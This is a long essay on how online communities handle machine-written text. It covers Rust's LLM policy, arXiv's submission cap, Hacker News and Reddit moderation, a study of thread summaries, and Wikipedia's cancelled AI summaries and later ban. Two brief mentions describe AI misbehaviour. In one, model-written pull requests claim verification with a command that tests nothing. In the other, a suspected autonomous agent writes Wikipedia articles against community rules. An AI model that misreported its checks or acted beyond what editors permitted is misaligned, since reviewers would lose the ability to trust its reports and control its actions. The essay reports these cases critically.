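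Another commenter suggested that readers paste the article into a model and ask it their questions, since they would get an answer in seconds and a busy author might never reply. This works for questions about the subject, but not for questions about why the author rejected an obvious alternative. The model has no access to the author's reasoning at the time, and the author may never have made that choice.

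Offices have a similar problem called "workslop", meaning machine-written work that looks finished but leaves a colleague to find out whether it is. One commenter in the same discussion had reviewed hundreds of AI-generated documents at work, many of them by less experienced colleagues. When a colleague writes a document unaided, a mistake shows what they have misunderstood, and the reviewer can explain it. If the document is machine-written, the reviewer can't tell whether the colleague misunderstood or just failed to proofread. Someone replied that this made no difference, because whoever submits a document is responsible for it. That settles who is to blame, but the reviewer still doesn't know what to explain.

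A programmer in the discussion used to judge how technical a conversation with colleagues could be by reading their code. Now people hand over complex code that the programmer knows they couldn't have written. These accounts come from people who chose to join a discussion of AI writing, so they explain how the extra work arises without showing how common it is.

### Rust's rules for machine-written code

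Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project's code, known as a pull request, but someone with experience of the project has to review it before it goes in. The main repository for the Rust programming language had 1,281 open pull requests in August 2026, when five of the project's teams adopted a policy on language models. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Nelson (2026), the policy's original author, described three problems that led to it.

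The first problem was that a polished pull request no longer reliably showed effort. A polished, well-tested pull request used to mean that someone understood the code and might stay to work on more of it, so reviewers were slow to reject one and willing to teach its author. Now the author may not understand the code, and if an autonomous agent wrote it, there may be no one to teach. Reviewers were also short of time. Rust has long had more people who want to write code than people willing to review it. Much of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea at all, and using a model to produce more code doesn't speed that up.

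The third problem was that people pasted a reviewer's question into a model and pasted the answer back. A reviewer who wanted a model's opinion could have asked the model directly. Some contributors also offered "Verification: git diff --check" as proof that their change worked. That command checks for stray spaces and leftover merge markers, but doesn't test whether the code works.

The policy lets people use models to "answer questions, analyze, distill, refine, check, suggest, review", though they must disclose some of these uses. It places much tighter limits on using models to create something.

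| Use of a language model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Private questions and analysis that nobody else has to read | Allowed without disclosure |
| Translating a message into English | Allowed with disclosure; people may also post in their own language |
| Finding a bug, or reviewing someone's work | Allowed with disclosure |
| Machine text in comments and descriptions of changes | Only if clearly marked |
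| Writing code | Only by prior arrangement, with disclosure and tests, and in non-critical parts |
| Writing code on which Rust's safety guarantees depend | Only for authors who are already experts in that area, and strongly discouraged even then |

These rules return much of the work to the contributor. Anyone who wants to submit machine-written code must first find a willing reviewer and write tests, even when the tests are hard to write. Reviewers may close a pull request that breaks the policy, and nobody has to review machine-written code unless they volunteered.

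Nelson also tried to stop people from hunting for offenders. The policy forbids harassing people for using a model, even when that use breaks the rules. Reviewers who doubt an author's word are to report their doubts privately to the moderators. Nelson wrote, "Style is not evidence". She admitted that some of the rules were unenforceable, but a plain duty to disclose lets moderators act on what people did without working out why.

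The policy stops short of a ban because the Rust project works by consensus and its members don't agree about AI. Some find the tools valuable, and others think their social and environmental harm rules out any use. Nelson didn't consider every rule in the policy wholly good. Her evidence is mostly her own and her colleagues' experience. The count of 1,281 open pull requests is an exception, but it includes human work and a backlog older than language models, and she put the number of machine-written ones only in the "dozens".

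### Two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers publish papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each one is a genuine piece of research on a suitable topic. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave the number of papers that it received in three Septembers: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The papers of September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

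On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris explained that a practical limit used to exist on how fast anyone could produce papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit, and the cap is a stopgap until arXiv works out what should replace it.

Many authors use AI for honest research, which arXiv allows if they disclose it, but Gault (2026) reported a rise in thin papers, dense AI-written papers, and single studies cut into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors sent in many low-quality papers and took up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. This could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. arXiv had already tried narrower measures. It stopped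 taking most computer science review articles and position papers in late 2025, required new authors to find an endorser in January 2026, and in May announced one-year bans for submitting slop.

The cap has not reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. Average growth over the previous two years was about 3% a month. One reason may be that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would take turns submitting. One month is too short to judge the cap, though, and it could still help moderators if it restrains the few authors Dietterich described.

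Avasthi (2026) objected to the principle of the cap. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days, and she argued that the cap ties the pace of published science to the hours that volunteers can spare. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. She disclosed that she had "ranted to Claude", had it organise her complaints into a post, and then revised the draft where she disagreed. Her criticism is partly fair, because the cap takes no account of quality, and a scientist with three good papers in October must hold one back. But arXiv is short of moderators' time, and it can't tell which papers are good until a moderator has looked at them.

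### Whether voting and moderation are enough

Forums had ways of dealing with bad text long before language models. In the December debate on Hacker News, one user doubted that the site needed a written rule, since readers already heavily downvoted "I asked the AI" replies, and people who ignore downvotes won't read the guidelines either. Another thought that if votes failed to bury such comments, the site should fix the voting system.

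Voting saves readers a great deal of time, but the voters still have to read the comments they hide. Suppose 100 people would each spend 2.5 minutes reading a 600-word comment, and five downvotes are enough to hide it. If the five voters read it to the end, they spend 12.5 minutes in total, which is 95% less than the 250 minutes all 100 readers would have spent. But if each comment takes one minute to generate, someone who posts 60 of them in an hour uses up 12.5 hours of the voters' time, and voters are usually a small and unpaid part of a community.

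Voters could keep up if they decided faster. If each needs only ten seconds to recognise a machine's style, five of them can hide the comment with 50 seconds of combined effort, less time than it took to generate. But they would then be judging the style without reading the content, and would hide comments by some people who write that way themselves. Fluent machine prose has made it much harder for a community to filter text carefully with little effort. On Hacker News, dang has said that voting alone is "never enough". He plans to have users give a reason when they flag a post, with suspected AI writing as one of the choices. A user asked whether that would make AI writing an offence in an article, and dang didn't yet know.

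Votes are also open to manipulation. Reddit gives users points called karma when others vote for their posts, and some forums admit only accounts with enough karma. A moderator of the site's large news forum told Lloyd and colleagues about an operation to sway opinion through accounts that had earned karma with automated comments. Another moderator rarely had to remove AI-generated posts but considered them the most threatening problem because they were hard to detect. A moderator of a cryptocurrency forum was less worried and said the problem had calmed down since early 2023.

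The interviews date from the summer of 2023, and the researchers chose moderators whose forums restricted AI content, so the interviews are better evidence of why people object than of how many do. The researchers also collected the rules of 87,596 English-language forums on Reddit. Only 4% had a rule about AI, compared with 20% of the largest 1% of forums. This difference is consistent with the concern about readers' time, since a bad post wastes more of it in a larger forum, though large forums may also just have more rules.

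In 2023, moderators could often spot machine text by its obvious mistakes, such as the "glaring errors in both style and content" one saw in answers about history. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, so moderators have to look harder. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examined AI-generated replies for Reddit forums on recovery from opioid use. Some replies followed the community's norms on the surface, but in ways that were inappropriate and could put people at risk. Moderators normally look for posts that break a rule, but with these replies they also have to judge whether a post that follows the rules helps the person it answers. The paper suggests labels to discourage AI replies when someone asks for medical expertise or first-hand experience.

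### Suspicion, and who leaves

Even fairly skilled readers who judge comments quickly by their style would make many false accusations. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are machine-written, and that readers recognise 90% of these and wrongly suspect 5% of the rest. They would correctly flag 45 comments and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half of their accusations would be false. These rates are invented, but the problem arises wherever most comments are still human.

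People who run or use these forums say that false accusations happen. In the December debate, tptacek said Hacker News users randomly accused others of posting machine text, even when spelling mistakes made it clear that a person had written the post, and called this "a pretty big problem". The moderator of a political forum on Reddit had told Lloyd and colleagues much the same in 2023 and considered such accusations a form of incivility, but nobody in either place had counted them.

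Accusing someone of using AI can also end the discussion of what they wrote. In the discussion of AI-written articles, one user argued that readers should judge a text by its premises and reasoning, whoever produced it. The reviewer of office documents wrote a friendly reply, then decided that the comment was "clearly" AI-written and regretted replying. The other user denied it. No one else could tell who was right, and the two had stopped discussing the original point. One Hacker News user wanted a rule against calling other people's comments AI slop because the quarrel usually distracts more than the comment did.

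Writers may end up changing how they write to avoid suspicion. dang said that readers are developing an allergy to prose that sounds like a model, and that a class distinction is growing between writing that uses AI and writing that doesn't. Readers with the allergy, he said, still look at the text but think less of it. Several users disliked the word "allergy" because it made a fault in the article sound like a weakness in its readers. Most articles that sound like a model may well be poor, but readers will also think less of a careful writer whose tidy paragraphs resemble a model's.

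The most serious claim is that good contributors leave, but the limited measurements available give it little support. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared forums where people ask for information with other forums, and its results rule out a fall of 8.3% in posts. Machine-written posts could have hidden such a fall only if their share of posts was about five percentage points higher in the information forums than in the others. But posts from 2024 and 2025 scored almost the same on an AI detector as posts from 2021 and 2022. The detector couldn't reliably recognise machine-written comments, so the result covers people who ask questions better than people who answer them, and it would miss experts who stopped answering.

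Several studies reviewed by Lloyd and colleagues found that Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, lost visitors, users and questions after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers attribute this to people taking their simple questions to a chatbot. That is a different cause from slop driving people away. Another study in the review found that banning AI on Stack Exchange reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers. A ban meant to protect contributors may therefore drive some of them away.

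## The view that text should be judged by its content and use

A ban on machine-written text removes good comments along with bad ones. People who hold this view would keep any comment that is true, clear and useful, whoever or whatever wrote it. When Hacker News added its ban on generated and AI-edited comments to its guidelines in 2026, one user made most of this case in *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*. The user argued that the ban's real purpose was to keep out shallow and generic comments, and that existing rules already covered those.

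### Where a claim comes from and whether it is true

The same user called the ban an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists accept it because experiments have confirmed it.

Some appeals to origin are sound, as Klement (2002) shows in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* If someone with good eyesight looks at a mat in daylight and comes to believe that a cat is on it, the way she formed the belief is a good reason to think it true. It is much harder to show that a belief is false from its origin. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is still right half the time, so learning that a belief came from one removes a reason to hold it without giving any reason to think it false. A belief's origin is a reason to think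 it false only if the source is wrong more often than right, and few critics of machine text would say this of current language models. "A machine wrote it" can therefore be a reason to doubt an unsupported claim, but it is hardly ever a reason to call the claim false.

The founder of LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, worked out when a reader can ignore the source altogether. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener with nothing else to go on should believe the geologist. But if both then give full technical arguments, equally good and with references that check out, the geologist keeps only a minor advantage. An expert's opinion is evidence mainly because the expert has probably seen good arguments, so someone who has seen the arguments too has little more to learn from the opinion. In symbols,

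P(claim is true | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A for someone who knows B. Yudkowsky compares this to a lawn sprinkler that runs only at night. Knowing that it is night makes a slippery pavement more likely, but the time of day tells you nothing more once you know that the sprinkler is on.

This reasoning applies equally to a language model. Comment 4 in the Mill Road thread said that studies support the bicycle lane. If it had named the studies and a reader had confirmed that they supported the lane, it would hardly matter whether a model had drafted the comment.

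Yudkowsky cautioned, though, that the reader has to be able to follow the argument, and that an expert is still more likely to know about evidence it leaves out. One commenter replied that people rarely publish everything that convinced them. Another, writing in 2024, thought popular cranks succeed because their listeners wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. Fluent machine text could mislead readers in the same way.

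Readers also have to decide what to read before they have checked anything. *The Genetic Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) advises paying attention to sources when clear-cut evidence is missing. Suppose a reader has time to check four of 20 comments. People wrote ten of them, including five worth reading, and machines wrote the other ten, including one worth reading. Four comments chosen at random will include two good ones on average if they are all by people, but 0.4 if they are all by machines. The reader should start with the comments by people, even though the one good machine comment will probably go unread. These numbers are invented, and the gap would shrink as models improve, but the example shows why origin can be a fair reason to skip a comment. It is still a poor reason to reject an argument that the reader has already checked.

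To skip machine text, readers must also be able to identify it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people on average don't distinguish AI-generated from human-made content reliably better than chance, and do worse with text than with images or voices. Evaluators often mistook AI-written documents for human work and rated them as better. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that people judged identical content differently depending on its stated author, most clearly by favouring content labelled as human-written.

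### Spell-checkers, editors and imperfect English

The Hacker News critic thought it arbitrary to forbid AI editing, since few people object to a writer using a spell-checker or asking a friend to proofread. Even Willison, who won't let a model write his opinions, uses one to proofread his blog.

Developers of the programming language Haskell argued about this in July 2026, while discussing a draft policy on language models. One of them, Moritz Angermann, asked whether he would also have to credit his text editor or answers from Stack Overflow. Wolfgang (2026) replied that users can understand what an editor does, but not how a language model behaves. This is a real difference, but most people couldn't explain how their grammar checker works either, and a friend's edits can also be surprising.

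Whether the author sees each change and can refuse it matters more. Unlike a model that returns a rewritten page, one that lists suspected typos gives the author that control, much as a spell-checker does. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models could reverse an essay's conclusion when asked only to correct its grammar. People who defend AI editing because it leaves the ideas alone therefore need to check that the ideas haven't changed.

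Rules against AI editing are hardest on people who struggle to write in English. The Hacker News critic argued that many brilliant engineers aren't fluent, and that AI editing lets readers judge their ideas instead of their prose. Angermann would be very happy for contributors to use a model to make their documentation clearer and more idiomatic. Such rules can also affect people who are ill. One Hacker News user told dang that they occasionally dictate comments with a model's help when they are unwell.

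Opponents answer that these writers are better off without the help. Wolfgang worried that people who let AI improve their prose won't learn to write better. In 2025 dang wrote that non-native speakers nearly always do fine on the site, and that it gains more from their original words. He also asked users to be gentle with newcomers, because he thought a lack of new users threatened the site more than falling quality did. *Don't Let LLMs Write for You* (2026) warns that AI prose can put readers off. Its author stops reading at the first hint of it, much sooner than at typos or broken English, partly because "human writing is evidence of human thinking".

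If most readers react like this, a nervous writer should post the imperfect version. But this advice depends on readers' current habits, and it doesn't help writers whose English others can't follow. dang also sees only the non-native speakers who post, and can't tell how many decided not to. Neither side has said how many people these rules keep quiet. Moderators can't reliably detect light editing, so a ban on it mainly restricts people honest enough to obey it.

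### Gwern's condition

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern welcomes machine text once a person has improved it. He suggests this rule for LessWrong and any other community that cares about quality. Someone who posts a model's answer must first check that its references exist and support its claims, and fix any mistakes. If a model edited the person's own draft, they must make sure the edits are improvements. The only exception is text posted openly as a sample of a model's writing.

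Gwern wants communities to downvote everything else as spam and ban the people who post it. He shares the worry about readers' time, and thinks writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. But he opposes banning AI outright, because he hopes it will make people better writers and thinkers.

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern, like the readers who ask to see the prompt, thinks slop adds nothing to it. He tries to measure a person's contribution by counting their choices in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and picking the best of four is two.

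His examples are pictures. A typical blog illustration is the first result from a prompt of one to three words, and contains fewer than ten bits of information from its creator. He estimates that one of his own contains up to 65 bits. About 20 came from the wording of the prompt, 20 from repeatedly picking the best of four candidates, and 13 from ratings that had tuned the image generator to his taste. The rest came from a reference style and small edits. His picture contained roughly six times as much of this information and took perhaps 100 times as much work.

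Gwern predicts that readers will prefer works with more bits, but he hasn't tested this. Counting bits also suits pictures better than factual writing. If an author checks every reference in a draft and finds them all correct, the text doesn't change, but readers have much better grounds to rely on it, though they can't see that anyone checked. A rule that relies on authors to improve machine text may often fail, since most writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues left it unchanged.

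Gwern's account does not fit summaries well. Someone who presses a "summarise" button adds almost nothing, since the instruction is the same for every thread. But nobody could work out the summary from that instruction alone, because its information comes from the comments. A summary can therefore be useful even if nobody put effort into it, although Gwern's rule would still require someone to check it before posting.

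### What readers would do without a summary

A summary of a long thread leaves out much of it, but most people would never have read the whole thread. *Through aggregation to deliberation?* (Peters and Ziegele, 2026) reviews research on what people do when a discussion is too long. People often read only a few prominent or extreme comments, so rude and superficial ones keep attracting attention while better ones go unnoticed. This can distort readers' impression of public opinion, because they treat comments as a sign of what others think.

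On Mill Road, the three most-liked comments all favour the lane. The machine summary at least mentions worries about parking and traffic, so it would give a fairer picture to someone who would otherwise read only those three.

Defenders can admit that summaries have faults and still recommend them to anyone who would otherwise skim, and some forums welcome summary bots. The argument doesn't apply to someone who would have read the whole discussion, which takes about a minute for ten comments.

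### An experiment with forty comments

Peters and Ziegele also tested how a summary affects people who can also see the comments. In 2023 they recruited 670 people in Germany and kept the 643 who passed a quality check. Everyone saw an invented social media post about legalising cannabis, with the same 40 comments, which were mostly real ones from Facebook and totalled 1,182 words.

The 332 people in the control group saw only the post and comments. The other 311 also saw one of three summaries above the comments:

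- **Arguments:** three for legalisation and three against, such as the risk of psychosis.
- **Facts:** three on each side, with figures or references to experts, such as the number of deaths from alcohol.
- **Opinions:** seven, ranging from support to opposition, such as "Cannabis should not be legalized".

Participants rated how overloaded and how well informed they felt, and judged whether five statements about cannabis were true. They also rated how likely they were to comment, and most then wrote a comment. The researchers scored 537 of these comments on reasoning, civility, engagement with other users, and expression of feelings and experiences.

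The table compares everyone who saw a summary with the control group. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.

| Outcome (scale) | Average without a summary | Change with a summary | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling overloaded (1–7) | 3.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Correct answers (0–5) | 3.21 | +0.35 | +0.31 |
| Feeling informed (1–7) | 3.79 | +0.30 | +0.24 |
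| Willingness to comment (0–10) | about 2.2 | about +0.55 | about +0.18 |
| Quality of comments (0–4) | about 1.2 | about +0.06 | about +0.25 |

The figures for willingness and quality combine direct and indirect effects that the researchers list separately. Every change favors the summaries, but all are small. Many people hardly noticed the summary. Afterwards, 27% of those who had one said they had not seen one, and 22% of the control group thought they had. Forty comments may also be too few to overwhelm anyone, since even the control group rated its overload below the middle of the scale. A thread of 400 comments might produce larger effects, but this study can't show that.

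The type of summary mattered mainly for knowledge. People who saw the facts answered 4.06 of the five questions correctly on average, compared with 3.40 for those who saw the arguments. People who saw the opinions scored 3.20, no better than the control group. The summary of facts stated some of the answers, which explains part of its advantage.

People who saw the arguments knew less than those who saw the facts, but felt about as well informed (4.20 and 4.15, respectively). Peters and Ziegele discuss this danger as the "illusion of knowing", in which people think they understand something better than they do because it was easy to read. Each extra point of feeling informed went with 0.92 points more willingness to comment, while the number of correct answers was not significantly related to willingness to comment.

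A summary might therefore bring more confident people into a discussion without making them much better informed. People who felt better informed did write slightly better comments, which is some reassurance. But the researchers varied only the summaries, so they can't show that feeling informed caused either result. People who already cared about cannabis policy may have felt more informed and been keener to comment.

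The summary didn't replace reading the discussion in this experiment. People with a summary reported reading about as many comments as people without one. However, the experiment required everyone to keep the page open for at least 45 seconds, with the comments directly below the summary, while readers on an ordinary website can leave after the first paragraph.

Human coders wrote the summaries, so the study tests the effect of summarising rather than trust in machines. The coders also deliberately balanced the arguments and facts, with equal numbers on each side. A language model might produce a less accurate or less balanced summary, and readers might distrust even a good one if they knew a machine wrote it. Some of the gain in knowledge may come from seeing the same information twice, since the control group had no extra text to read. Peters and Ziegele suggest adding a control group that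 sees randomly chosen content instead of a summary.

### Discussions among thousands of people

The case for summaries grows stronger with the size of a discussion, because nobody can read thousands of contributions. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could help large groups of citizens deliberate, which means exchanging reasons before making a decision. Research on organised deliberation finds that participants learn facts, often moderate their views and become more willing to accept decisions they didn't want.

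Citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members. Public comment periods are open to everyone, but participants don't answer each other, and officials struggle with many near-identical submissions. Language models could group and summarise these contributions, work that would otherwise take teams of trained facilitators. Each additional participant would require little extra computing.

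Enríquez and colleagues set four conditions for using AI in this way. It must leave people free to make up their own minds, encourage respect between opponents, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and support citizens' participation without taking it over.

The researchers therefore distinguish finding agreement from generating it. If cyclists and shopkeepers on Mill Road had both asked for a loading bay, a system could point that out. Inventing a compromise and presenting it as what residents wanted would go too far. The researchers also want people to check machine-generated content, and they want AI assistance to be optional instead of on by default. They acknowledge that machine summaries tend to under-represent minority views.

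Enríquez and colleagues say that they are arguing for what AI should do, and that the evidence so far comes from carefully designed settings. Some critics fear that synthetic text will make it impossible to tell what a community really thinks. The researchers reply that AI should help people express and understand views without speaking for them, and that the alternative is to leave public debate to platforms built to maximise engagement. But a town could also run a forum with neither AI nor an engagement algorithm, and the researchers accept that such forums can work on a modest scale.

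Their conditions also limit how much time a summary should save. They want AI to make information easier to get, but not to spare people the slow work of understanding others and justifying their own views, because they think people change their minds through that work. A summary may help an official who needs the main themes of 64,600 responses, but do little for a resident who needs to think through her neighbours' reasons before voting. Software that puts a summary at the top of every thread also fails the condition that AI assistance be optional, because the resident sees the summary before she has read any comments.

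## The view that readers and communities should be given the choice

Enríquez and colleagues wanted AI assistance to be optional. Some people care more about having this choice than about the value of machine text. They accept a summary or a machine-written post if readers know that a machine wrote it and the people it affects have agreed to it. For example, in 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* exempted text in sections labelled as machine-written from the site's quality standards, provided that the post made sense without it.

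A site can meet one of these conditions without the other. The Mill Road forum could put a clearly labelled summary above every thread without asking anyone, or it could vote to allow summaries and then publish them unlabelled. It is also unclear who must agree. A button marked "summary by a language model" lets readers decide whether to use the summary, but the bus driver whose comment it condenses and the moderators who will have to deal with complaints get no say.

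### Wikipedia's plan for machine summaries

Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, while a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the servers and develops the software. In June 2025 the volunteers and the Foundation argued over its plan to put machine-written summaries above the articles.

The Foundation wanted to help readers who find the articles too long or too difficult. *Simple Article Summaries*, its project page on MediaWiki, notes that the articles are written well above the average adult's reading level. Volunteers already write easier versions in Simple English Wikipedia and the Basque Txikipedia, but few languages have such a project, and editors have to write about the same topics twice. The Foundation decided to have a language model simplify the text instead. According to its statement in Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea*,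 it used Aya, a Cohere model that anyone can download.

Each summary stayed closed until a reader clicked on it. It then opened with a note on how the Foundation had generated it and an "unverified" tag, which meant that no editor had checked it. The Foundation planned to change the tag to "verified" once editors had a way to check summaries.

Early trials went well. In October 2024 eight people tried a prototype with a summary of the article on dopamine and reported high trust in it. That December the Foundation added summaries to a browser extension that some readers already used. Readers opened a summary 825 of the 10,198 times they could have, or about 8%. In about three quarters of the 101 responses to a follow-up question, readers rated the summary useful. These readers had chosen to turn on the extension and open a summary, so they were probably keener on such features than most.

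The Foundation planned a two-week trial for June 2025 on Wikipedia's mobile site. It hoped readers would open more than 4% of the summaries without spending less time on the site or viewing fewer pages. These figures would measure readers' interest, but not whether the summaries were correct or whether anyone understood the articles better.

### What the editors objected to

The Foundation announced the trial on 2 June on Wikipedia's *Village pump (technical)*, where editors discuss the site's software. The first two replies were "Yuck".

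Some editors objected that the summaries were wrong. The Foundation had illustrated its plan with a summary of the dopamine article. The editor Chipmunkdavis compared the summary's five sentences with the article and found only the first accurate. The third linked dopamine to a sense of pleasure, but the article attributes this idea to popular culture and reports that pharmacologists now think dopamine affects how strongly people are drawn to something. The fourth credited dopamine with helping people focus, which the article doesn't mention. The eight people in the usability test had a high level of trust in a summary of the same article, so their trust was poor evidence that the summary was accurate.

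Wikimedia Foundation staff had already called the quality of the summaries "sometimes spotty", even after a legal and quality review, in a software-tracking ticket titled *Simple summary experiment*. Cohere had supplied a better prompt and a newer version of Aya, but staff closed the request for new summaries as "declined". The plan on the project page was to reuse the browser extension's summaries in the mobile trial.

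A better model might have resolved this complaint. One editor asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the dopamine article and found that every point in the summary appeared in the article's opening section. But another editor, who had written the article on Genghis Khan, asked Gemini to summarise it and counted two inaccuracies in 162 words.

The editors who were worried about Wikipedia's reputation would have objected even to accurate summaries. They thought people valued the site in 2025 because humans still wrote it. One editor predicted that thousands of people would hear about the trial on social media, conclude that Wikipedia no longer cared about checking facts, and never learn that the trial had ended.

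Other editors saw a threat to the way they work together. Every Wikipedia article already opens with a summary, called the lead, which editors can change and argue about. They may spend weeks on the wording of a contested lead, and the one for the article on Donald Trump is based on dozens of recorded agreements. An editor called Scaledish compared the model to a single contributor with known faults whom the Foundation would place at the top of every article, where other editors could not change the text. The Foundation did intend editors to moderate the summaries eventually, but that would have given volunteers a second summary of each article to maintain when many were already busy clearing away machine-written drafts.

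Editors also complained that nobody had consulted them. The announcement linked to an earlier discussion of the idea, whose only participant was another employee of the Foundation. The Foundation was surveying a random sample of editors at the time, but people who took the survey said that its questions were about who should manage the summaries and left almost no room to reject them. The last set of questions also reversed the order of the answers, and several people nearly chose the opposite of what they meant.

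WhatamIdoing, an experienced editor, defended random sampling because only about one registered editor in 500 ever posts on the village pumps, so arguments there mostly reflect the views of very active people. When another editor asked the Foundation to rely on random surveys, Barkeep49 answered that the 85 people in the discussion were probably fairly representative of those who would have to moderate the summaries. Random surveys are better for finding out what editors in general think, but the discussion is a better guide to whether anyone would check the summaries.

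### Whose consent was missing

One editor argued that the Foundation would be experimenting on readers without their consent, and that an opt-in trial would be different. The trial was in fact opt-in, since readers would have had to accept an invitation and then open each summary. This would have given them as much choice as most supporters of this view ask for.

The editors had no such choice. They had legally consented to reuse long before, since Wikipedia's licence lets anyone adapt its text with credit, and search engines and chatbots already summarised it. But they had not agreed to publish the summaries under Wikipedia's name. A reader who opted in and read something false about dopamine would have blamed Wikipedia, including the editors who wrote the correct version underneath. Individual choice doesn't prevent this harm, because one reader's decision to open a summary affects the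 reputation of people who had no part in that decision.

A few editors saw merit in the idea. One had no objection as long as the summaries were optional, since some readers would prefer five sentences to a 13,000-word article. Another, Femke, agreed that many technical articles were far too difficult but opposed the trial, wanting editors to approve each summary before any reader saw it. A third found it worrying that Wikipedia could not run even a two-week experiment.

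On 4 June, about 43 hours after the announcement, the product manager paused the launch. She promised that the Foundation would not bring summaries to Wikipedia without involving editors. Many editors replied that they wanted the Foundation to cancel the project.

### Whether the trial ever began

Press accounts differ on what the Foundation had paused. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* described an experiment that "showed users" the summaries. Engadget corrected its story on 13 June to clarify that the trial had never started.

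The Foundation's records confirm the correction. Its launch ticket, *Deploy Summaries pilot to 20% of anonymous mobile users for 5341 articles* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2025), shows that on 28 May the developers found they had missed a step in preparing the software, so they could not launch before Monday 9 June, which turned out to be five days after the pause. The Foundation had planned to show the invitation to 1% of readers that Monday and 10% that Wednesday. Staff later closed the ticket as "declined".

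Wikimedia Foundation's *Summaries* (2025) records that staff switched on the survey of editors for 20% of logged-in users of English Wikipedia on 3 June. This may have led some people to think the trial itself was running.

The records are less clear about how many readers would have taken part. The launch ticket's title gives 20% of anonymous mobile users, but staff gave it that title only on 4 June, the day of the pause. The ticket's body and the public announcement both give 10%. That share of mobile readers would have received an invitation, and only those who accepted could have opened the summaries, which would have been available on 5,341 articles.

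In September 2025, developers removed the experiment's leftover code. One wrote in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Article Summaries* (2025) that another team might look into a similar project, with much more community involvement at the start.

### What Wikipedia's editors decided next

Editors then made rules about machine text in the articles themselves. In August 2025, English Wikipedia began allowing editors to nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual week of discussion. An existing guideline forbade using a language model to write a new article from scratch but did not cover additions to existing articles.

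On 20 March 2026 editors closed that gap. The rule, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, forbids using language models "to generate or rewrite article content". Editors may still have a model suggest basic corrections to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other editions of Wikipedia. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2.

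Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, was concerned about scale as well as quality. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that a suspected AI agent named TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others early that month. Lebleu pointed out that an agent can work 24 hours a day and so disrupt far more than any human editor. Barkeep49 supported the rule on the grounds that Wikipedians care about humans writing their content. Unlike Lebleu's concern about disruption, this objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine-written article.

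German Wikipedia had adopted a similar ban in February, with nearly two thirds of participants in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The German ban also allows machine translation, as well as AI tools for finding errors and doing research.

These votes let the community choose, but they limited what individual readers could choose. A reader who is happy to use a machine-written article can't find one on Wikipedia, but can get something similar from any chatbot. That seems fair to readers, who lose little. It is harder on editors suspected of using AI, since the English rule itself warns that some people naturally write like a language model. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly the editor's own work.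 Complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Foundation had failed. This is one side of a continuing dispute, but it shows how hard it can be to prove that a person wrote something.

In September 2026 English Wikipedia's editing software began warning people who paste in text that still contains hidden data from a chatbot. The check does not judge anyone's writing style. People who retype the text or remove the data will not see the warning.

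### The EA Forum tries asking authors

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its moderators considered either banning machine text, which they called the "authoritarian" option, or leaving everything to readers' votes, which they called "laissez-faire". They rejected both, for reasons given in the forum's policy (EA Forum, 2026).

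A ban would have taken language models away from writers who find them very helpful for getting their ideas across. Some readers also don't mind machine text, and one moderator was surprised by how many said so in a poll on the site. But another moderator noticed that some people had answered as if AI could already write as well as humans, so the poll may have overstated how many readers accept what models write now.

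The moderators thought votes alone would fail because poor machine-written text takes time to recognise. They had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, padded with repetition.

The moderators chose a "liberal" option that lets readers decide what to read. Authors who used a model to write their text had to say so at the top of the post. The moderators considered this less burdensome than using marked blocks, as LessWrong does, because authors didn't have to separate the model's words from their own.

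One problem with self-disclosure was that careful authors disclosed too much. Some added a note when they had used AI only for research, or had not used it at all. One commenter thought the site's default warning box was scaring people into listing every use, and found notes about copy-editing tiresome to read. Fairless (2026) had called for strong norms of disclosure that February in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, which begins with a note that Claude and Grammarly lightly copy-edited the post.

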